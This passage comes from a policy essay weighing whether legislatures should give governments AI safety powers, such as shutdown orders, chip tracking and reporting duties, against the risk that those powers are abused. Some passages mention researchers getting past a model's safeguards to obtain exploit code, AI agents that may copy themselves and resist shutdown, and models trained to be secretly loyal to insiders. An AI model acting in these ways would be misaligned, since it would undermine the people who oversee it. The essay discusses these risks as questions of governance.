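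Lohn would ask experts for more than a single probability, and shows that two experts could both report a 25% chance of catastrophe on very different evidence. One might have strong evidence for that figure. The other might know almost nothing, with evidence that supports only 0.1% confidence that a catastrophe will happen and 0.3% confidence that it won't. The first expert's estimate is clearly above the 2% threshold, but the second expert's evidence fits almost any probability above or below it, so a legislature that relied on the second expert would be acting on a guess.

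For some powers, the dispute over probabilities matters much less. Suppose a reporting duty removes a tenth of the danger and adds a 2% risk of an abuse that causes a loss of 1, such as leaked trade secrets. The duty breaks even at a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, so even many people who think the danger is remote should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to such a duty. It would not be worth its risk, though, if the chance of catastrophe were negligible.

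Better safeguards can also win votes from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. If a further safeguard halved the shutdown power's added risk of abuse to 1% without making shutdowns less effective, the power would break even at a 1% chance of catastrophe instead of 2%. A legislator who had always put that chance at 1.5% could then support the power.

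## What should be done when either choice could bring irreversible harm?

Break-even analysis lets a legislature weigh one loss against another. Many people object to doing that with irreversible harms and would follow a simpler rule of avoiding the worst case. That rule can't settle whether to grant an AI safety power, because it forbids both choices. Refusing the power might lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone, and granting it might help a government stay in power permanently.

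### A principle that forbids everything

Environmental lawyers call a rule of this kind the precautionary principle, and it has weak and strong versions. A weak version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, note that a government could comply and still do nothing, as long as it gave some other reason. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect.

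In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson attacked the most extreme version, which he called the "catastrophe principle". As Turner and Hartzell explain, he split every version into three parts: the damage feared, how much anyone must know about its cause, and the remedy. Under the catastrophe principle, the mere possibility that something will cause a catastrophe is enough to require action. Pascal used similar reasoning to argue for Christian belief, since unbelievers might suffer for ever. The usual reply is that some other god might punish people who believe for that reason. The catastrophe principle has the same weakness, because for all anyone knows, the precautions could cause a catastrophe too. For example, an order to shut down an AI system might prevent that system from stopping a pandemic.

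*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes a similar objection without relying on far-fetched possibilities. Regulation and inaction both carry ordinary risks, so a strong version of the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein argues that people think the principle guides them because they look at only some of the risks, often those that come easily to mind. Two legislators could apply the same principle and vote in opposite ways because one had just read about the Hugging Face breach and the other about J. Edgar Hoover.

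Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives the best answer to this objection. Under Steel's consistency requirement, a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that the same version would forbid. If several precautions pass this test, the least burdensome is best. Requiring a minimum of evidence before the principle applies would not be enough, because a precaution's side effects might also meet that requirement. If no version could consistently recommend a preemptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle can't justify it.

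Suppose a legislature adopts this rule: "If there is documented evidence that something could do society irreversible harm, restrict it." If the escapes of 2026 count as such evidence about advanced AI, the rule would restrict advanced AI. It would also forbid an open-ended emergency power over every AI system in the country, because rulers have used emergencies to build dictatorships, as Rafael Trujillo did after the Dominican hurricane. But it could recommend an order that stops one model for 72 hours, because orders like that have no record of leading to dictatorship. To be consistent, anyone who refuses all AI safety powers because abuse is possible must accept that a catastrophe is also possible.

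The test depends on the standard of evidence, though, so an advocate could choose a standard that the risk they fear meets and the other side's does not. Turner and Hartzell add that a demanding standard makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases it is meant for. As with counting past misuse, it would help to write the standard down before looking at the evidence.

### Guarding against abuse above all

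Americans had a version of this argument in 1787 and 1788, while deciding whether to ratify their Constitution. A critic writing as Brutus held that "the people should never authorize their rulers to do any thing" that would injure them. David Hume had earlier advised designing governments as though every official were a knave. Hume's advice can make sense even if most officials are honest, provided one bad official does more damage than several good ones can make up for.

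Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* compares such rules with the precautionary principle in environmental law and also mentions the George W. Bush administration's "one percent doctrine." Vice President Dick Cheney had said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if it were certain. Both Brutus, who would withhold a power because abuse is possible, and Cheney, who would use one because an attack is possible, give probability little weight.

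In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule argues for weighing every risk, including those that precautions create. His main historical example is the standing army. Brutus and his allies wanted to ban peacetime armies because a ruler or general could use one to seize power. Alexander Hamilton replied that a ban would expose property to foreign invaders, and that an invasion would destroy liberty as well. He also warned that if the states rejected the union, they would arm against each other and their governments would drift towards monarchy. Joseph Story, a judge who later wrote a commentary on the Constitution, thought the right course was "to check the undue exercise of the power, not to withhold it."

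Congress got the power to raise armies, but it could fund them for no more than two years at a time. Standing armies did not become a regular feature of the federal government until after the Civil War, which suggests to Vermeule that a ban on them was unnecessary. But the funding limit and the suspicion stirred up by people like Brutus may have contributed to that restraint. The example is therefore better evidence for granting a limited power than for ignoring the fear of abuse.

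A more worrying argument is that strict limits can cause the abuse they are meant to prevent. Hamilton thought tyranny had perhaps come more often from powers seized in an emergency, under a weak constitution, than from broad lawful powers. In a modern version, checks and balances block reforms until the public welcomes a strongman. Vermeule cites evidence for this from Latin America, but he calls the danger remote and acknowledges that the evidence is contested, because already unstable countries may have been more likely to choose presidential systems.

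Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the power to tax was not the power to destroy "while this Court sits." If a minister misuses a shutdown order against one company, a court can cancel the order and may award damages. But a ruler who has made his power permanent will probably have replaced the judges, and no court can do anything after human extinction. So Holmes's argument supports granting powers whose worst plausible abuse would leave the courts working.

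### The reply from defenders of precaution

*A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, objects that if a power grab by the executive threatens the constitutional system's existence, balancing it against other risks is hardly the best policy. This objection isn't decisive for AI, because those other risks can include a threat to human existence. The review's more damaging complaint is that the book doesn't define how much weight each risk should get, so neutral-sounding language about risk can hide the bias of whoever assigns the weights. An official who wants a shutdown power could consider all the risks and still choose weights that justify it.

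Another defence of a strict rule is that people who balance risks make predictable mistakes, such as neglecting harms that are hard to measure or giving in to organised interests. A rule adopted in calm conditions could protect them from these mistakes. Vermeule answers that there are biases on both sides. Fear of terrorists can distort a decision, but so can what he calls "libertarian panic", in which vivid memories of past abuses make justified measures look sinister. He accepts that a strict rule may still be best in areas where the biases do favour one side.

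The balance of political pressure probably depends on the AI power. A company's lobbying against a shutdown order may offset the government's eagerness to issue one, but the people whose data passes through monitored chips have no such lobby. Strict rules against abuse are therefore easier to defend for secret monitoring than for public orders against large companies.

### What waiting is worth

When a decision is hard to reverse, it may be better to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, developed this idea in 1974. A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still flood it later, but nobody can restore a flooded valley if people turn out to value it highly. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value. The OECD uses the more precise term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.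 Quasi-option value exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates this to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment. A company that can't reverse its investment in a factory may benefit from waiting for better information about demand, even if the factory would be profitable on average.

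But refusing to act can also be irreversible. Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* argues that permanent damage from pollution is a reason for a government to act sooner, while costs it can't recover are a reason to do less or act later. The economist Sims adds that political inflexibility can also make a policy hard to undo, and reports that for pollution, economic irreversibility often matters more than environmental irreversibility. Applying that finding to AI would require new estimates, because the damage could include human extinction.

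The break-even example of the legislator who thought a 4% and a 0.4% chance of catastrophe equally likely shows how the two effects combine. The shutdown power is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if the chance is 4%, and 0.08 − 0.4 = −0.32 if it is 0.4%. Granting the power permanently today is therefore worth the average, 0.04.

Now suppose that a year of research will reveal which figure is right, and that the benefits and harms are spread evenly over the ten years. A legislature that waits will create the power only if the chance is 4%, and will get nine-tenths of the 0.4, or 0.36. The probability of that is 50%, so waiting is worth 0.18, more than four times the value of an irrevocable grant.

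But the legislature could also grant the power now and repeal it if the research shows that it was a mistake. It would gain the full 0.4 in the good case and lose only one year's share of the 0.32, or 0.032, in the bad one. The average is 0.184, slightly better than waiting. So the choice depends on f, the chance that a legislature that waits can no longer create a useful power, and k, the chance that a legislature that grants the power can no longer revoke it:

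value of waiting = 0.18 × (1 − f)

value of granting now = 0.184 − 0.144 × k

| Chance that the power can't be revoked (k) | Value of granting now | Waiting is better only if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.184 | Never better |
| 10% | 0.170 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.112 | 38% |
| 100% | 0.040 | 78% |

If the legislature learned nothing from the research, its average estimate would be the same at the end of the year, and nine-tenths of 0.04 is only 0.036, so waiting would be slightly worse than even an irrevocable grant. The legislature would learn almost nothing by just watching for a catastrophe, because a decade without one barely changes the odds. A delay is worthwhile if someone uses it to run tests that could change the estimate, such as tests of whether escaped agents can copy themselves and resist a shutdown.

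### Could a legislature still create the power later?

A parliament can usually pass a law a year after rejecting it, but f may not be close to zero, because the law might no longer work by then. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI.

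The paper considers a plan in which governments gather AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training runs above a certain size. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Restraint is therefore much easier before somebody trains a dangerous model than afterwards.

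Barnett lists 15 ways of losing control and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are continued progress in training methods, new ways of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of models that can run without human help. Governments can't make researchers forget a method. The reversible ones include lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections, since governments can recover their political will.

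Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on computation. The computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to the paper's estimates. After two years, a model that once required 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Anthropic's proposed law, would need 1/9 as many at the slow rate and 1/3,600 as many at the fast rate. A legislature that waited two years and then adopted the same threshold would pass a much weaker law.

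Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, so governments should act early instead of waiting for a signal that may come too late. The first claim is convincing, but a country can also slide into permanent one-party rule without a clear warning, so the lack of a signal supports caution about either choice. The ratings are one researcher's judgements and come without probabilities. They give good reason to think f is well above zero for limits on training, but not to choose a specific figure such as 10% or 50%.

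They also suggest that f differs between powers. A reporting duty would still be useful after chips had spread widely, and a government could still order a company to switch off a model running in its own data centres. But tracking chips gets harder with every untracked chip sold. If a legislature can adopt only one measure early, urgency favours tracking over a general shutdown power, although officials could also misuse tracking in secret more easily.

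### Could it still revoke the power?

Some of the preparations Barnett recommends are easy to undo. A government could end mandatory reports by repealing the law. Another proposal, that new chips work only if they can prove their location, would be harder to undo. It requires the mechanism to be always on and tamper-resistant so that smugglers can't disable it, but those features would also make it harder for a later government or a chip's owner to be sure that the tracking had ended.

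In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme form of preparation. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, for example, stopping every attack might require governments to watch everybody. Bostrom describes a system in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human monitors to suspicious behaviour. He does not propose introducing it now, but considers building the capacity and leaving it switched off. He warns that this would carry a risk even if nobody intended to turn it on.

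Equipment that keeps open the option of restraining AI can also give a future ruler the option of watching or silencing opponents. Economists' examples of option value tend to overlook this difficulty, since leaving a valley unflooded does not make it easier for someone else to flood it. Keeping such equipment has positive value only if the chance of good use outweighs the chance of bad use, so an unused monitoring system needs the same analysis as an active one.

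The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) considers the other extreme, asking what could make totalitarian rule last. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed partly because their leaders died, their successors lost faith in the system, and people could compare their lives with those in freer, richer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no outside rivals, and better surveillance or longer lives for rulers could solve some of its other problems. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He raised the estimate to 25% if the world came to have only one country and lowered it to 0.1% if the number of countries did not decline. He also thought that preventing totalitarianism might conflict with preventing other global catastrophes.

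Caplan's numbers are personal guesses, but his reasoning suggests how to keep k low. If China and the United States inspect each other, they remain independent governments, each with a reason to expose the other's abuses. A single world agency with its own enforcement powers would be more dangerous. Barnett argues that restraint has to be global, and the choice between these two forms matters a great deal.

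| Harm | What could end it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nobody to repair the damage |
| Dictatorship in one country | A ruler's death, revolt, defeat or pressure from abroad | The deaths and the lost decades |
| Worldwide totalitarian rule | Perhaps only a collapse from within | Little memory of any alternative |
| A lapsed statute | A new vote | Any harm done during the gap |
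| An installed monitoring system | Repeal, and new software or chips | Copies of what officials collected |

A decision can be easy to reverse even when its consequences aren't. A legislature can easily renew a lapsed statute, but it might not be able to undo a catastrophe that happened during the gap. Even when a harm is irreversible, we still need evidence of how much the power would change its probability. If that evidence is too weak, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

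### Three decision rules, three answers

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choices like this. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means comparing each option with the best one available in the same situation, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Maximizing expected value means choosing the option with the lowest expected loss.

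In this invented example, a dangerous AI system has a 1% chance of escaping, and rulers have a 2% chance of trying to make their rule permanent. The two never happen together, and if neither happens, there is no loss. Even if the legislature refuses the rulers the AI safety power, they can do some damage with other laws.

| Option | Loss if the AI system escapes | Loss if rulers try to entrench themselves | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss |
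|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 10 | 100 | 50 | **1.2** |
| Grant a narrow power | 70 | 30 | 70 | **20** | 1.3 |
| Grant a broad power | 50 | 60 | **60** | 50 | 1.7 |

A legislature using maximin would grant the broad power, one using minimax regret would grant the narrow power, and one maximizing expected value would grant neither. Steel points out that some authors base the precautionary principle on maximin and others on minimax regret, so a legislature told to follow the principle could grant either the broad power or the narrow one, depending on which version it used.

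Under maximin, the legislature would still choose the broad power even if the chance of an escape were one in a billion. The choice also depends heavily on how an analyst ranks the two worst outcomes. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If an attempt at entrenchment could produce a loss of 110 under either power, the legislature would refuse both. If instead the powers might fail, so that an escape could cause a loss of 100 whatever the legislature did, all three options would have the same worst case and maximin would give no basis for choosing among them.

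Steel lists the four conditions under which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin, and he would use it only when all four hold: nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. An AI safety power would fail at least the second condition, since none is sure to work. Steel also observes that several other rules agree with maximin when all four conditions hold, so these easy cases don't show which rule to follow in hard ones.

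Minimax regret gives a more moderate answer here, but an irrelevant option can change it. Suppose someone adds total surveillance to the list, with a loss of 15 if the AI system escapes and 95 if rulers try to entrench themselves. The narrow power's largest regret rises to 55, because its loss of 70 is now compared with 15. The broad power's largest regret stays at 50, so the rule switches to the broad power. Total surveillance has a largest regret of 85, so the rule would not choose it. An advocate could exploit this by adding an outrageous proposal to the list.

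Expected value does not have these problems, but it needs probabilities, or in this example only their ratio. Refusal is best if an escape is less than two-thirds as likely as an attempt at entrenchment, the broad power is best if an escape is more than one and a half times as likely, and the narrow power is best in between. Legislators who can't agree on either probability may still agree on which range the ratio falls in. Expected value is the best of the three rules for this decision, provided that legislators try several ratios and say which ones would change the answer.

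They can also change the options. Suppose a sunset clause made the narrow power harder to keep, cutting its loss under entrenchment from 30 to 15 without changing its usefulness against an escape. Its expected loss would fall from 1.3 to 1.0, below the 1.2 for refusal, so it would be the choice under both expected value and minimax regret.

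## Who ends up with the power if the government is refused it?

When a legislature refuses the government an AI safety power, someone else still decides whether to release a dangerous model and when to switch it off. That person may make worse decisions, or be harder to control, than the official who would have held the power.

The economist Harold Demsetz made a general version of this point in "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint" (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets spend too little on invention and that governments should therefore pay for more. Demsetz objected that this compared a real market with an ideal that no real government would achieve either. He called this comparison the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other.

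In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), the law professor Neil Komesar argued that anyone who wants to move a decision from one institution to another has to judge both by the same test. His test was participation, meaning who has enough at stake, and can learn enough without too much effort or expense, to influence what the institution does. He also warned that institutions tend to get worse together. If a problem is too complicated for customers to judge, voters and judges will probably struggle with it too.

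Both sides of the AI debate make the mistake Demsetz described, which is to compare a real institution with an ideal alternative. Some advocates list the failings of AI companies and conclude that a regulator should decide, without considering how a real regulator would perform. Some critics list the FBI's failings and conclude that nobody should have the power, as if refusing it to the government would make it disappear. Refusal could leave companies to decide alone, lead the executive to improvise with older laws, let foreign states act, or leave nobody able to act, and several of these can happen at once. The best evidence is about executive improvisation, because it happened in June 2026.

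### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. This account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

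The two sides disagree about what came next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Rozenshtein quotes, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic called it narrow and minor.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent it. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

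Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later, revealing the order's legal basis. The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order also covered British and Canadian users, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. The letter also relied on a provision of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein notes that the House thought this necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered such access.

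On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent the department twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the statute's procedure for public notice, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and what would end the ban. Another company sued five days later.

The department backed down in two stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

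By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The department had imposed the ban without publishing any evidence of its own. Based on the public evidence, the ban looks like an overreaction.

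### A missing law or a warning?

Some lawyers blame the lack of a suitable statute. Officials believed they faced an urgent danger, so they used the closest law available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader safety rules, the department may have no choice but to issue private, one-off directives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar argument in the spring in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, writing that governments that fail to prepare sensible rules end up improvising worse ones in a crisis. He was writing after the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic complied, though it was unclear what law allowed this.

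Others see the order as a warning about what the same officials would do with more authority. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that some observers took the order as further punishment of a company the Pentagon had already blacklisted. Noble and McSherry (2026) complained in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the order.

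The government's explanation fits either account. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw. A regulator can reasonably be stricter with a developer that won't fix a problem, but an official could call any company that refused an order reckless.

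The ban's quick end is some evidence that it wasn't purely a punishment, since a vindictive government could have kept it longer. But Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a "significant compute allocation". The company had been cooperating on testing for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway.

A legislature needs to know whether a new statute would displace the improvised powers or add to them, and arguing about motives won't settle that. Suppose officials have a 4% chance of seriously abusing older laws over ten years, and a new statute would carry a 3% chance of serious abuse. Ignoring the small overlap, the statute adds three percentage points of risk if officials keep using the older laws as before. If it displaces half of the older abuse, it adds one point, and if it displaces all of it, total risk falls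 by one point. In the earlier invented example, where the fully corrected benefit is 0.32 and the loss from abuse is 20, the legislature could tolerate 1.6 extra points. It should therefore grant the power only if the statute displaces at least 35% of the older risk.

### What the 1978 Act displaced

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 is a good test of this question. For decades, American presidents had authorised wiretaps for national security without asking a judge, and in the 1970s a Senate inquiry showed that officials had used some of them against political opponents and activists. In the Act, Congress created a special court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. It also declared that this law and the ordinary criminal wiretap law were the "exclusive means" for such surveillance, and it repealed a clause that presidents had cited to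 claim a separate power.

For about 23 years this seems to have worked. The court issued roughly 200 orders in 1979 and about 1,000 in 2000, and historians know of no large programme of domestic wiretapping outside the Act during that period. But officials continued to improvise where the Act didn't apply. It covered electronic surveillance but not physical searches, so in 1993 the attorney general approved a warrantless search of the home of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow. The following year, Congress extended the Act to physical searches.

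Exclusivity failed after September 11. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court's approval. The phone records programme began under the same authorisation and came under court orders only in 2006. When The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005, the Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly allowed them by authorising military force against al-Qaeda. A federal appeals court dismissed a challenge in 2007 because the people suing couldn't prove that the NSA had listened to them. In 2008 Congress created Section 702, which made much of this surveillance lawful, and again declared the statutes exclusive.

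So the Act displaced improvised wiretaps in ordinary times but not in the emergency, and the government came out of the emergency with a broader statute. That is discouraging for AI, because officials would use a shutdown or blocking power mostly in emergencies. But the Bush programme lasted more than five years because it was secret, and nobody could block a popular AI model secretly. An exclusivity clause should therefore restrain blocking orders more than chip monitoring. One statute can't show how often a law displaces improvised powers, so similar clauses in other laws would be worth studying.

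### The June order under a tailored law

A bill before Congress already contains such a clause. Jay Obernolte, one of the four members who had questioned the ban, introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly mentioned this one, which would rule out the kind of argument the Justice Department made in 2005.

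The clause has a large gap because it applies only when officials cite imminent catastrophic risk as their reason for acting. The June letter cited military-intelligence uses. A future secretary could send the same letter, avoid mentioning catastrophe and argue that the clause didn't apply. Congress could close the gap by covering every security-related restriction on a model, but it would then need to exempt ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending a model's weights to a hostile army.

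If Lutnick had used the bill's procedure in June, the order would have been unlawful on Anthropic's account of the facts. The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53. If the danger is help with a cyber weapon, that help must also be "not otherwise publicly available" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), and other models on the market could do the same thing.

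But a court might never have ruled on this. The bill allows a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before anyone has done a technical assessment. The order can last 45 days, and the courts can't review it until the secretary issues a final order. The June ban lasted 18 days, so under the bill the secretary could have imposed and withdrawn it without having to defend it to a judge. The bill preserves claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that a company could use this exception to argue that a particular order was retaliation for its speech.

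The bill would still have improved on what happened. The secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order and send Congress a copy within three days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the department would have had to disclose its evidence and justify the order, though it could have taken 30 days to decide. The ban would have been better explained, but not necessarily shorter. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days would fix much of that delay.

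The administration has meanwhile continued without a statute. In early August it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. It can also draw on many existing laws. LawAI's memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding among the promising ones. Refusing the government a new power would leave all of these in place.

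### Companies deciding alone

If the executive did nothing, AI companies would decide, and they deserve the same scrutiny as a government agency. They do have some clear advantages. Developers usually know their models best, and Anthropic fixed the reported flaw within about two weeks. Companies also can't imprison anyone, and their customers can leave.

Companies already exercise some of the powers that critics don't want governments to have. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can catch people evading Fable 5's safeguards. It also chose which organisations could use Mythos to find holes in their own software before attackers did. Both decisions may well have been sensible, but no voter approved them, and organisations that Anthropic left out had no right of appeal. Constitutional protections for speech and privacy wouldn't have helped, because they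 mostly restrain governments. Reddie notes that such companies act as gatekeepers though their commercial incentives may conflict with the public interest.

A company's secret use of its own best model is harder to assess. Customers can't object to a model they have never heard of, and competitors can't test it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a few insiders could keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves, or train a model to be secretly loyal to them and then sell it to the government. They worry about heads of state as well as company executives. No executive is known to have tried any of these scenarios, but a critic who would refuse a government power because of what officials might do should take the scenarios about as seriously. California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use are a modest check, because companies write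 the assessments themselves.

Voluntary promises are a weak substitute for law because the company that makes them can change them. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That April, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's change has a rationale, since one company's restraint achieves less if its competitors ignore the danger, but it also means that the promise may disappear when competition is fiercest. Anthropic's June promises to the government are voluntary too, and the company called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers.

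Komesar's point about participation applies here. AI companies have enough at stake to follow every decision about their models, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm don't. This imbalance would affect a regulator too, because the same companies would lobby it. Giving the decision to a government agency helps only if the agency also hears from others, such as independent evaluators or the operators of power grids and hospitals.

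### Foreign governments, or nobody

Foreign governments may act even if Washington doesn't. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious systemic risk. A company might respond by changing the model everywhere, which would subject Americans to a decision made by officials they can't vote out. Or it might leave the European market and carry on at home. The Commission would also find it hard to stop a company in California from using a model internally.

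Governments sometimes want to widen access to models as well as restrict it. European officials pressed Anthropic to give important European firms access to Mythos, and the White House refused to let Anthropic do so. China has less reason to listen to either side. One of the models that reproduced Amazon's finding was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and no order to Anthropic could have affected that model.

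The remaining possibility is that nobody can act. This comes closest to what some opponents of AI safety powers want, because no official has a power to abuse. It also happens once copies of a dangerous model's weights have spread. The government could still use such a model against its opponents, and so could anybody else. This outcome counts against refusing the power only if granting it earlier would have prevented the spread.

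### Dividing the power

A legislature can divide the power among several bodies, as the FRONTIER Act does, though some of the Act's divisions are less complete than they appear.

| Body | Job under the bill | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce secretary | Issues, renews and ends emergency orders | Must consult the department's AI security chief but can overrule that official |
| Outside verifiers | Assess the largest developers and report imminent danger within 72 hours | The developer hires them and the department licenses them |
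| Federal court in Washington | Reviews final orders | Usually can't review provisional ones |
| Congress | Receives every order | Would normally need a new law to end one |

Requiring two bodies to agree makes abuse less likely but also blocks some justified orders. Suppose an official would approve 90% of justified orders and 20% of unjustified ones, and a second body would do the same. If both must agree and they judge independently, 81% of justified orders and 4% of unjustified ones go ahead. If the second body copies the first half the time, the figures are about 86% and 12%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the second body's independence. A judge with secure tenure would provide much more protection than the AI security chief, who is appointed by the commerce secretary and so would provide little.

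Any one body should be able to raise an alarm. If a verifier, an employee or another agency can each report a dangerous model, the government is less likely to miss it, and a false alarm does little harm as long as someone else has to approve any order. The bill's 72-hour rule works this way. But the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risks. Anthropic also wants to keep the power to block models at the federal level, according to WIRED. There are good reasons not to let fifty states shut down models separately, but they apply much less to reports, which several governments can read at once.

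### One national project

Some people would instead put the most advanced development into a single government-backed project. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A single project could reduce racing between American companies and would leave fewer sites to guard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposed the idea, mainly because it would concentrate power.

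Such a project would lose the outside scrutiny seen in the June episode. Researchers at a different company found the flaw in Fable 5. Anthropic could run the same test on OpenAI's models to argue that the ban was excessive, and it could criticise the order publicly because it was a private company. In a single project, the people who build the model, judge its safety and decide how the state uses it might all answer to the same president. An employee who objected would have no comparable American project to join.

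The FRONTIER Act would do little to restrain a project like this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Congress would need to write separate limits before the project began. It could, for example, give outside evaluators permanent access to the models and require court approval before any agency used them against people inside the country.

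## What must a state prove to human rights courts?

Congress could leave such limits out of an AI law and answer only to American judges, but European legislatures also have to satisfy two international courts. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights to 46 countries, including Britain. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to EU laws and to national laws within the scope of EU law. Both courts test proportionality, and both have often ruled on security powers that critics feared would be abused.

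### Five steps and the evidence for each

| Step | What the judges ask | Usual evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Could people know when officials may use the power? | Statutes, regulations, published codes | The state |
| Legitimate aim | Does the power serve an accepted purpose, such as public safety? | The stated purpose, and sometimes proof of a threat | The state |
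| Suitability | Does the power help? | Case studies, statistics, tests | The state, with challengers free to dispute it |
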